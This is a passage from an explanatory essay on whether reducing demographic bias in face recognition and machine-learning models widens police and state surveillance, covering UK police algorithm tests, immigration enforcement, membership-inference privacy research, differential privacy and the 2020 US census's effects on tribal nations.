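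Immigration agents have also detained Native Americans far from the border. *Native Americans are getting swept up in immigration raids* (Kunesh, 2026) describes how agents near Minneapolis dragged Jose Roberto Ramirez, a 20-year-old citizen of the Red Lake Nation, from his car on January 8. His aunt showed them his birth certificate and US passport, but they held him for several hours before releasing him without charges. Agents have refused tribal identity cards that airport security accepts. Christine Yellow Bird, who runs a tribal office in Fargo, North Dakota, told Fortune (2026) that she always carries hers and "never thought I would have to carry it for my own safety".

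Kunesh does not mention face scanning in these encounters. A reliable scan might have confirmed Ramirez's citizenship in seconds, which could have helped if an officer was honestly unsure. But agents who disregard a passport may also disregard a match, and the scan would put another citizen's face in the government's records for 15 years.

Near the border, much of the surveillance of Indigenous people does not rely on faces, so it can track people whom face recognition software fails to recognise. The Border Chronicle's *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes ten surveillance towers in and around the Tohono O'odham Nation in Arizona, checkpoints on every paved road out of its land, and number-plate cameras that officials have disguised, some of them inside traffic cones. In *A person becomes a collection of data points* (Monroy, 2026), the scholar Tiara Roxanne describes ELITE, Palantir software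 that shows immigration agents possible targets on a map and estimates how likely each person is to live at a given address, partly from records of public benefits.

### How many of the cases began with fairness work

Nobody has shown that closing a gap for the sake of fairness led to targeting in any of these four cases. For Uyghur detection, a state had its own suppliers build the tool. The US government used Mobile Fortify and CBP One despite their errors. CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe remains unresolved, since nobody has shown that the company received the faces or that its software improved.

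Four cases cannot show how often inclusion leads to persecution, especially as journalists and campaigners are more likely to investigate a Uyghur alarm than the training data of an ordinary camera. If a police supplier had quietly used an inclusive dataset to reduce its errors, outsiders would probably not know. The Zimbabwean case could still change the count. A delivery record for the voters' photographs, and tests of CloudWalk's software on Black faces before and after, would show whether the company received the photographs and whether they made its software more accurate. Showing that this harmed anyone would also require evidence of whom the Zimbabwean police then looked for.

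## Whether removing racial bias leads to wider police use

The British case, unlike the Chinese and American ones, can show what happens when a government sets out to remove racial bias from a police system. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, measured the bias in a national face recognition system, bought a replacement and paid for more face recognition cameras. Chinese police instead ordered software to detect Uyghurs, and American immigration agents used an error-prone app without waiting for a better one.

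British police use face recognition in three ways. A retrospective search compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with photographs of people the police have arrested. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. Officers can also photograph somebody in the street and use a phone to search for their face. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, forces mainly use software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. The controversy over bias concerned Cognitec's software for retrospective searches. The live cameras use a different algorithm, so replacing Cognitec's does not make them fairer.

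### What the tests of the old algorithm found

Police forces have been able to run retrospective searches on the Police National Database, which now holds more than 19 million custody photographs, since 2014. A 2021 update increased correct matches sevenfold, but Home Office tests the next year found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups.

The Home Office then commissioned a closer study from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test with 401 volunteers, whom the police had recruited from acting agencies and their own youth cadets. The laboratory searched for the volunteers' faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The database contained a photograph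 of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore a false positive.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold were as follows.

| Threshold | People on file correctly found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
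| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software produced a false match in about one in ten searches for Black women who were not on file, compared with one in 1,000 for white women. The rate for Black men was four in 1,000, so the average for Black people obscures most of this difference.

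In a retrospective search, a false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect and is usually from the same group as the person in the security footage. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests it used but would make up 9% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.70, while White men accounted for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of wrong top matches. The estimate assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one does not have, so the true proportions will differ. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

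### The higher threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. A high enough threshold removes false matches for every group, and therefore the differences between groups.

The higher threshold leads to more missed matches, and the rates of these also differ by race. At 0.90, the old algorithm missed about 13% of the Black volunteers who were on file, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. For Black men, the rate was 17%. The higher threshold therefore protected innocent Black people from false suspicion but made Black suspects slightly harder to find.

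The higher threshold lasted about a month. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now returned "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision. According to the documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

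Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of the lost leads were useful, but the laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate. If the higher threshold was 0.90 and police photographs were as clear as the volunteers', the software would have found 91.9% of the people on file and nobody else. Matches in 14% of searches would then mean that about 15% of searches were for someone on file. At the old setting, those searches could account for at most 15 of the 56 percentage points. The other 41, almost three quarters, would have come from searches that returned only the wrong people.

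But police photographs are often much worse than the volunteers', and blur lowers the score of a true match. With such pictures, the higher threshold would also have removed many genuine leads. The forces' complaint was reasonable if most of the leads they lost were genuine, and much less so if most were false. The police could have checked this by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

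Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The police reply that trained operators compare the faces before passing a match to an investigator. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use.

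The bias drew no public objection during this period because it was kept secret. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first heard of it in October 2024, around the time of the reversal. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. In April 2025, before the ICO knew, the police inspectorate encouraged forces to make fuller use of retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

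### The replacement from Idemia

The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and announced that it had already bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and photographs, in which the new algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, on Idemia's scale. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm would have found everyone on file and falsely matched nobody in this test, so error rates would have been the same for every group.

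The new algorithm is also much fairer outside that range. This table compares the two algorithms' false positive rates at settings where they make a similar number of errors overall.

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

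In this comparison, white people do worse with Idemia's algorithm than with Cognitec's, which made almost no false matches for them. But the police have no reason to use such a low threshold with clear photographs, since a higher one would avoid the errors with no drawback.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A test can miss a real difference, especially in a small sample, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women.

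If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Searches using different pictures of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together, so a cautious estimate counts each woman as one trial. With 60 Black women, their false positive rate could be as high as 3/60, or 5%. If every search counts separately, and Black women had a proportionate share of the searches (about 590), the limit is 0.5%. The right figure is probably between the two.

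The national database is also about 100 times larger than the laboratory's. If a search of 180,000 photographs had a 0.05% chance of a false match, a test of 590 searches would probably find no errors. But at the same risk per comparison, a search of 19 million photographs would have about a 5% chance of a false match. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 gives the police some protection, because they can set the threshold well above the highest false score in the test. A larger database will contain closer lookalikes, though, and the test can't show how much they would narrow that gap.

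Picture quality is another uncertainty. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a security camera may capture a small, blurred face from above. The laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for poorer images. If they lower it to get more leads, as they did in 2024, differences between groups may return. At a setting with a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by ethnicity and sex narrowly missed statistical significance. At thresholds far above the ideal range, the software missed more Black women than Black men, a statistically significant difference.

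The test therefore supports the claim that Idemia's algorithm is far less biased than Cognitec's and can work without measurable bias on good photographs, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will be unbiased with whatever pictures and thresholds the police use.

### The decisions of November 2026

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a press release from 4 November, nevertheless describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". Forces will be able to start using it in 2027. The release also mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition cameras available to police in England and Wales.

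The government promised new limits at the same time. The law will require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex and race. Police will be able to use live face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog will oversee them and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Under these rules, failing a bias test could make it much harder for a force to use the technology, while passing would help it justify doing so.

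The government openly wants wider use. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" among its aims, alongside safeguards and oversight. William Webster, who advises the government independently as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, expects face recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the planned law but asked how it would define necessary and proportionate use, who would judge whether a use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The bill had not yet gone before Parliament.

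Ministers had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias in retrospective searches had affected anyone. Its findings on 291,341 searches came out in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells facial recognition software, comments on them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). It advises police to treat a match only as a lead, look for other evidence, have a second trained person compare the faces and record these checks. The advice also applies to Idemia's algorithm, since an officer who has heard that the software is unbiased may question its matches less.

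The data protection regulator had already found weaknesses in these searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that in the regulator's audits, police complied better with the rules on live face recognition than with those on retrospective searches. Forces still needed to check their systems for accuracy and bias, obtain images from appropriate sources and avoid keeping them too long. A new algorithm can reduce the bias, but it doesn't change where police get the images or how long they keep them.

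### The police case for wider use

Even without complaints of bias, the police would have a good reason to want more face recognition, because it helps them find people wanted for serious crimes. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using face recognition in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape.

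The most detailed figures come from Croydon, in south London, where the force tested fixed live cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. Officers monitored the cameras remotely while colleagues waited in the street to make stops. The Home Office reports 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. Overall crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%.

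According to *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the force said the cameras scanned almost half a million people and gave a single false alert. There was about one arrest for every 2,900 people scanned. Statewatch could not confirm the figure because the force had not released its full evaluation.

The arrests are strong evidence that the cameras found wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence for the cameras, because it might have happened anyway or been caused by having more officers on the street. Comparing Croydon with similar parts of London that had no cameras would help to separate these explanations. Still, opponents of the Croydon cameras have to accept that some of those 173 people would probably have remained free for longer without them.

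At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The Home Office mentions no arrests among the other 79, whom the system had apparently identified correctly. Checks on convicted sex offenders have wide public support, but this case shows that a watchlist can include people whom the police want to check on rather than arrest. The proposed law would have to specify who else can be included.

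### Where the cameras go and whom officers scan

An unbiased algorithm can still contribute to unequal policing if officers use it more on one group. Notting Hill Carnival celebrates Caribbean culture and draws many Black Londoners, so face recognition there scans a crowd with an unusually large share of Black people. If the Croydon error rate held there, very few Black attendees would face a false alert, but far more would have their faces checked without having done anything to attract attention.

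The choice of whom to scan is easier to measure when an officer takes the picture. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) summarises figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from South Wales Police. In 2025, officers used phones to scan 257 adults and 14 children, and 24% of the people scanned were from ethnic minorities. These groups make up about 7% of the local population, so a member of an ethnic minority was about four times as likely as anyone else to be scanned.

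Ethnic minorities also made up 11% of people arrested in the area. Relative to their share of arrests, they were still about two and a half times as likely to be scanned. The numbers are small (roughly 65 people), and legitimate reasons might explain part of the difference. More than half of the scans involved people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

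Officers make this choice before the software runs, so a better algorithm cannot correct it. By making false matches less likely, it may give officers less reason to keep an innocent person longer after a scan, but it could also make them more willing to scan people in the first place. Two of the children were under ten, and the laboratory's tests included no volunteers under 12.

A more accurate algorithm will also be better at matching photographs that police arguably should not have. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that police have kept images of people they arrested but never charged, or whom courts later cleared. If police arrest somebody at a protest and release her without charge, her photograph may stay in the database. Idemia's software might then find her in a blurred picture from the next protest, even if Cognitec's would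 have missed her.

### Evidence that bias holds police back

Researchers had already criticised face recognition software from IBM, Amazon and Microsoft for bias when the companies pulled back from it in 2020, which suggests that such findings can discourage companies from selling the technology. However, they did so during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so concern about bias was not the only pressure on them. Microsoft also pulled back even though it had nearly closed the gap that the Gender Shades audit exposed, so fixing a publicly known bias did not lead it to sell more face recognition to the police.

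After the three American companies withdrew, British police forces could still buy facial recognition from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, so the withdrawals did little to slow police use of the technology.

In Britain, Essex Police paused its live face recognition because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). If the force resumes once it is satisfied with a test, removing bias, or at least the suspicion of it, will clearly have led to more surveillance. The ICO's survey suggests how this could happen on a larger scale. Asked what mattered most in regulating police face recognition, 53% of people mentioned accuracy and 33% mentioned safeguards against bias. Some of them would presumably accept wider police use if they believed both problems were solved.

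Supporters of expansion already use this argument. When the government published its plans in December 2025, the former counter-terrorism chief Neil Basu said the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. He added that it still needed legal safeguards and oversight.

Idemia's algorithm may also encourage wider use by making searches more useful to the police. With the old algorithm, they had to choose between a threshold with little bias and one that produced many leads, and they chose the one that produced many leads. If the new algorithm works as well on police photographs as it did in the test, they won't have to make that choice. The laboratory notes that the algorithm may also serve phone searches, for which British police have no national system yet. The test results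 will help the government decide whether to build one.

### Evidence that police expand anyway

The history of retrospective searches suggests that racial bias does not stop police from using the software widely. British police ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, with software that had known problems for at least part of that time. Searches of the national database rose by 330% in one year. When police chiefs learned in 2024 how biased the software was, they corrected it for about a month and then went back to the setting that produced more leads.

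Live face recognition has grown just as quickly. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites a count by the consultancy Leapwise of 613 live deployments from 2015 to September 2025, 76% of them in 2024 and 2025. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition. Phone searches were also spreading, and neither expansion had to wait for Idemia's algorithm. According to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, Merseyside Police gave the tool to 125 officers in one pilot area, and West Yorkshire Police planned to follow.

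If Basu is right about the live system, its rapid growth fits the theory that removing bias allows wider use. But retrospective searches also grew rapidly while their software was still biased. Since use of both grew, something else probably drove much of the growth, such as better overall accuracy or political support for arresting more suspects. Removing bias may have made the expansion easier to defend without being its main cause.

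Opponents who favour prohibition have objections that an unbiased algorithm does not answer. For example, the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, urged readers to tell the government that they did not want live face recognition on their streets. Campaigners who objected mainly to bias are in a weaker position, because the Home Office can now show them a good test result.

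British evidence so far suggests that a finding of bias can delay police use of face recognition when the finding is public and somebody with the power to stop the technology takes it seriously, as in Essex. Such a finding has much less effect when officials keep it to themselves and the police find the biased system useful. Leaving Cognitec's software uncorrected would have been a poor way to protect Black people from surveillance, since police kept searching with it and its false matches mainly affected Black and Asian people.

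### What the 2027 roll-out could show

Idemia's algorithm will allow a better test if some forces adopt it before others. Researchers could compare how many searches each group of forces runs before and after the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early adopters go from 1,000 searches a month to 1,600, while forces still waiting go from 1,000 to 1,400. The waiting forces added 400 searches without the new algorithm, so it would account for about 200 of the early adopters' 600 extra searches. This assumes that searches would otherwise have grown at the same pace in both groups. If the keenest forces switch first, the comparison will exaggerate the effect.

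Those 200 searches could still come from better accuracy rather than less bias. To separate the two, researchers would need to know which forces had limited their searches because of bias. If removing that objection matters, those forces should increase their use more than the others after the switch. Minutes of the meetings at which police chiefs approve new uses would also help, especially if the chiefs cite the laboratory's results as a reason.

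The police would also have to publish the thresholds they use, which they have so far refused to do. If they set Idemia's threshold below the ideal range to get more leads, part of the racial gap could return without any change in the software. Results by ethnicity and sex, including the number of matches that later proved wrong, would show whether it had.

The number of searches alone doesn't show whether wider use harms anyone, because a force could double its searches to find rapists or to identify demonstrators. Forces should therefore record the purpose of each search and what happened to the people it found, including those they questioned and released.

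## Whether equal accuracy costs minority members their privacy

A police search exposes the people whom police use a finished system to find. Training can also expose the people whose records were used to build the system, because an attacker can sometimes tell from a model whose data it was trained on. Researchers usually measure this risk with membership inference, an attack that tests whether a person's record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, and learns only whether it was included. This matters little if the training data were holiday photographs, but if they were all records from an HIV clinic's patients, inclusion reveals that the person was a patient there.

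### Why models memorise small groups

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a skin disease from photographs of 10,000 light-skinned patients and three dark-skinned ones. The model can learn what the disease looks like on light skin, and removing any one of the 10,000 would barely change the model. Three photographs may be too few to reveal a pattern on dark skin, so the model may memorise those three instead. Its predictions for them will then be unusually confident, and an attacker who has one of the photographs can notice this.

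*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines memorisation as how much training on an example changes the model's chance of labelling that example correctly. If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when the photograph is in its training data and 40% of the time when it is not, the memorisation score is 0.55.

Feldman argues that if developers tried to avoid this by making the model ignore one-off examples, the model would be less accurate. Real data contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, so many kinds appear only once in the training data. Memorising such an example helps the model get the next one of its kind right, but is useless if the example is an outlier that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to determine whether more of its kind will appear, so the model has to memorise both sorts to be as accurate as possible. In Feldman's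 numerical example, with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than that of the best possible model.

The argument applies only if rare kinds make up a sizeable share of the data and few labels are wrong, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out. It also requires that the model cannot infer the rare cases from the common ones. If the disease looked much the same on all skin, the model could learn most of what it needed from the 10,000 light-skinned patients. Feldman's rare kinds also need not be groups that people would recognise, since a white patient with an odd rash can be as rare as a Black patient with an ordinary one.

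### Equalised odds and the attacker's advantage

Equalised odds, a common definition of fairness, requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for every group. Suppose a bank's model approves 90% of the majority applicants who would repay a loan but only 70% of the minority applicants who would. In both groups, it also approves 10% of the applicants who would default. The false positive rates are equal, but the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model does not satisfy equalised odds.

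An attacker has the same two rates. Suppose she tests 100 people who were in the training data and 100 who were not, and labels 70 of the first group and 45 of the second as members. Her true positive rate is 70% and her false positive rate is 45%. Her advantage is the difference, 25 points. Random guessing would give her an advantage of zero.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether making the first pair of rates equal across groups increases the attacker's advantage. Their fairness method trains a model repeatedly, changing how much each kind of error counts until the gap between groups on the training data is below a chosen limit. Their attack measures the model's error on a record and classifies the record as a member if the error is below a cut-off. Earlier attacks used one cut-off for everyone, but Chang and Shokri set a separate one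 for each subgroup (people of the same group with the same true outcome) and chose it with knowledge of who was in the training data. Their figures are therefore close to the worst case for this kind of attack.

They used invented data and three real datasets: 16,672 law students, 24,391 bank customers and 4,302 people from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. This table gives the attacker's advantage, in percentage points, over the subgroup that the original model served worst.

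| Data, and the groups compared | Original model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 21 | 37 |
| Bank customers, by age | 22 | 29 |
| COMPAS, by race | 22 | 30 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 14 | 18 |
| Law students, by race | 42 | 64 |
| Law students, by sex | 45 | 58 |

The cause is clearest in the invented data, where only about 25 training records came from the worst-served subgroup. The fairness method raised the model's accuracy on those records from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on new people from the same subgroup rose only from 42% to 54%. Most of the improvement was therefore memorisation, and the subgroup's memorisation score doubled to 0.58. For one record, the attacker's chance of a correct answer rose from 63% to 93%.

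Leakage also grew as the fairness rule tightened. For the worst-served law students in the comparison by race, the attacker's advantage was 42 points with no rule, 55 when the model's error rates could differ by up to 10 points between groups, and 64 when they could differ by only 0.1. But the model's accuracy on new people from that subgroup rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%.

Judging by the sizes of the groups, though, the worst-served law students, who lost privacy, were probably the few members of the white majority with the less common outcome. For non-white students with that outcome, the attacker's advantage rose only from 45 to 49 points, although the model's accuracy on new people like them fell from 29% to 23%. Among the bank customers, a minority did lose privacy. The attacker's advantage rose from 29 to 41 points for the smallest subgroup, which was 0.7% of the data and apparently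 consisted of customers under 25.

A model can also achieve equality by getting worse for the group it served better. When Chang and Shokri used a method that adjusts a finished model's answers, accuracy for a better-served subgroup fell from 86% to 48%, and the attacker's advantage over the worst-served subgroup fell from 28 points to 10. Making very simple models fair also reduced privacy only slightly, because they could not memorise much. The loss of privacy comes from forcing a flexible model to do better on people it has too few examples of.

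### Why later studies disagree

*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) called the trade-off between group fairness and privacy fundamental. It relied partly on other researchers' proof that in some cases no model can satisfy both a strict privacy guarantee and exact fairness. Experiments since then have produced much less consistent results.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result with neural networks in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*. One of their models judged whether people in photographs were smiling, and had different error rates for men and women. They retrained it on blends of examples from both groups. The gap between the sexes fell from 21.7 to 5.6, overall accuracy rose, and a standard attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 53.2%, which is close to guessing. Training on blends had made the model less confident about most of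 its training photographs, so they no longer stood out.

But the same researchers found a way round this protection. An attacker with predictions from both the old model and the fair one can compare them, because fairness training changes the scores of training records differently from those of other records. The comparison raised the attack's success rate to 60.6%, slightly above the rate for the original biased model. An attacker could get both sets of predictions by querying a company's service before and after an update, and could prompt that update by reporting the bias. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) extends the warning to attacks that infer a person's private attributes.

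Other fairness methods hardly affect leakage. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) studied models that rely on misleading clues, such as identifying waterbirds by the water behind them. The groups these models served worst were also the easiest to attack, by a factor of about ten in two image datasets (one of celebrity faces) and about four in two text datasets. Zhang and colleagues then applied two of the best methods for helping the worst-served group, and its accuracy improved. But on the celebrity faces, an attack that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of outsiders still correctly flagged between 4.6% and 4.8% of that group's members, the same as before.

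Differences between the original models may explain much of this disagreement. Chang and Shokri's neural network had learned fewer than half of the worst-served subgroup's training records, so the fairness rule pushed it to memorise the rest. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on bird photographs already fitted about 97% of their training data. They had already memorised the rare examples, so making them fair added little further memorisation.

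The broadest comparison, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested five fairness methods and three attacks on several types of model, using ten versions of six real datasets and one synthetic one. No method consistently raised or lowered the risk. A version of the method Chang and Shokri used gave the strongest protection in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly in single trees and neural networks, the two types they had tested.

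The smallest groups, however, were the most exposed whichever fairness method or attack the researchers used. Suleymanov and colleagues explain that if a model learns about a group mainly from that group's own n records, each record supplies about 1/n of what the model learns about the group. One person's influence on the model is therefore ten times greater in a group of 100 than in a group of 1,000. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) had already described how models overfit minorities, and so serve them worse and make them easier to attack.

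Accepting a biased model therefore doesn't protect a minority's privacy, since its members are usually easier to detect than other people even when nobody tries to make the model fair. Fairness training can add to that risk, and developers have to test for it in each case. All these results come from laboratory attacks on standard datasets, so they don't show how often such attacks have harmed people in practice.

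### Differential privacy and its cost to small groups

Differential privacy is the main defence against membership inference. It adds random noise so that the result is almost as likely with or without any one person's record. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, apart from a tiny allowance, where epsilon is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. If epsilon is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and the attacker's advantage cannot exceed about 11 points. If epsilon is 8, as in Suleymanov and colleagues' neural networks, the factor is almost 3,000 and the formal guarantee is very weak, although the noise can still defeat many attacks in practice.

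To train a model this way, a developer limits how much each example can change the model, then adds noise to the sum of these changes. Suppose each example can contribute at most 1 and the noise is typically about 50. If 10,000 majority examples change the model in the same direction, their sum can reach 10,000 and the noise hardly matters, but 30 minority examples can add up to at most 30, which is less than the typical noise.

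Feldman's theory can be used to estimate how much more error a limit on memorisation adds for a smaller group. If two equally varied groups have 50,000 and 10,000 training examples, and there are ten possible labels, limiting memorisation to a score of 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Differential privacy with an epsilon of about 1.8 adds the same amount of error.

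Some losses are far worse. When Suleymanov and colleagues applied differential privacy to a random forest trained on the bank data, accuracy for customers with the less common outcome fell by 55 points for those under 25 and by 43 points for older customers, to below 5% in both groups. Accuracy rose for everyone with the common outcome, because the model had almost stopped predicting the less common one. The model scored better than before on some fairness measures because its accuracy on the less common outcome was now very low for both age groups.

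Developers can reduce the trade-off by starting from a model that has already learned general features from other data. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the celebrity faces, stricter settings could protect the worst-served group, while looser ones improved accuracy for that group. When they trained a model from scratch on the bird photographs, stricter settings did not significantly change the leakage.

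Feldman also suggests giving groups different privacy settings, which could give a minority better accuracy in exchange for weaker protection. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes a fairness measure that would reveal such trade-offs by comparing the benefit each group gets from a model with the privacy it gives up. The paper doesn't settle who should accept the trade-off on a group's behalf. Under the CARE principles, an Indigenous people would make that decision itself.

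### The 2020 US census and tribal nations

The US Census Bureau faced this trade-off with the whole population. It promises to keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes detailed tables that outsiders with enough computing power can combine with other data to work out individual answers. Abowd and Hawes (2022) write in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that the older ways of disguising the data had become "too fragile", so the bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020.

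*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the main method. The software produces noisy counts from the confidential records, makes them consistent with one another and with certain figures the bureau left exact, and writes a new file with one record for each person and each housing unit. Separate software produces the most detailed tables. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the bureau added noise to population counts for detailed races and ethnicities. *SafeTab-H* (Sexton, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) covers household statistics broken down by the householder's American Indian or Alaska Native tribe and village.

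A tribal government has good reason to want these tables to be both accurate and confidential. It may need accurate tables to plan housing or clinics. But if an exact table showed that a village had one rented home headed by a member of a certain tribe, neighbours would know whose it was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise has a standard deviation of 5. In a city of 40,000 people, nobody would notice it. In a village of 40, the published figure has roughly a one in three chance of being off by more than 5 people, or an eighth of the population. A standard deviation of 1 would make the village's figure much more useful, but it would also give much less protection to a family that is the only one of its kind there.

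Correcting the noisy numbers creates further errors. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an account by the researcher danah boyd, explains that the data for drawing electoral districts must be consistent and cannot include negative or fractional people. Enforcing these rules produces oddities unrelated to privacy. For instance, if the true count of a group in some place is zero, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 would give a negative count about half the time. Replacing every negative count with zero would add about two nonexistent people per place on average, or about 200 across 100 such places. If the total has to stay the same, the same number must be subtracted from places where the group does live.

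Confidentiality can also make a count more accurate, because people who don't trust the government may not answer. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (Clifton, Malin and colleagues, 2022) reports that American farmers were withdrawing from data collection over privacy concerns. Tribal members with long experience of governments misusing their records might do the same, and statistical methods can't recover the missing answers.

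Clifton and colleagues also describe controlled access, in which approved users work with confidential data in a secure setting. That could give a tribal government better figures without publishing them. But the tribal government would need a federal agency's permission to study its own people, a requirement that Indigenous data sovereignty is meant to end.

### The risk in collecting ethnicity labels

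Checking equalised odds requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have that information. According to *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, European privacy law allows them to collect data on race, religion and sexuality only under strict conditions, and lawyers elsewhere often advise against collecting it, partly because a company that discovers discrimination may be liable for it. But not collecting such data can also do harm. Many American states and localities left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino people.

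A company can ask people for their ethnicity, pay workers to label it from photographs or other records, or have software guess it. Asking is usually the most accurate and gives people some control, but many will refuse to answer. Paid workers can label everybody, though they make more mistakes. Software is cheap enough to guess the ethnicity of millions of users, who may never find out. Facebook drew criticism when people learned it had been inferring its users' "ethnic affinity".

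Somebody could use any of these lists to refuse minorities jobs or housing, or to train an ethnicity classifier of the kind Chinese police have used to find Uyghurs. Leaving out the most sensitive label may not help much, because a government that wants to deport undocumented immigrants can make a fair guess at who they are from country of birth, language and contact lists.

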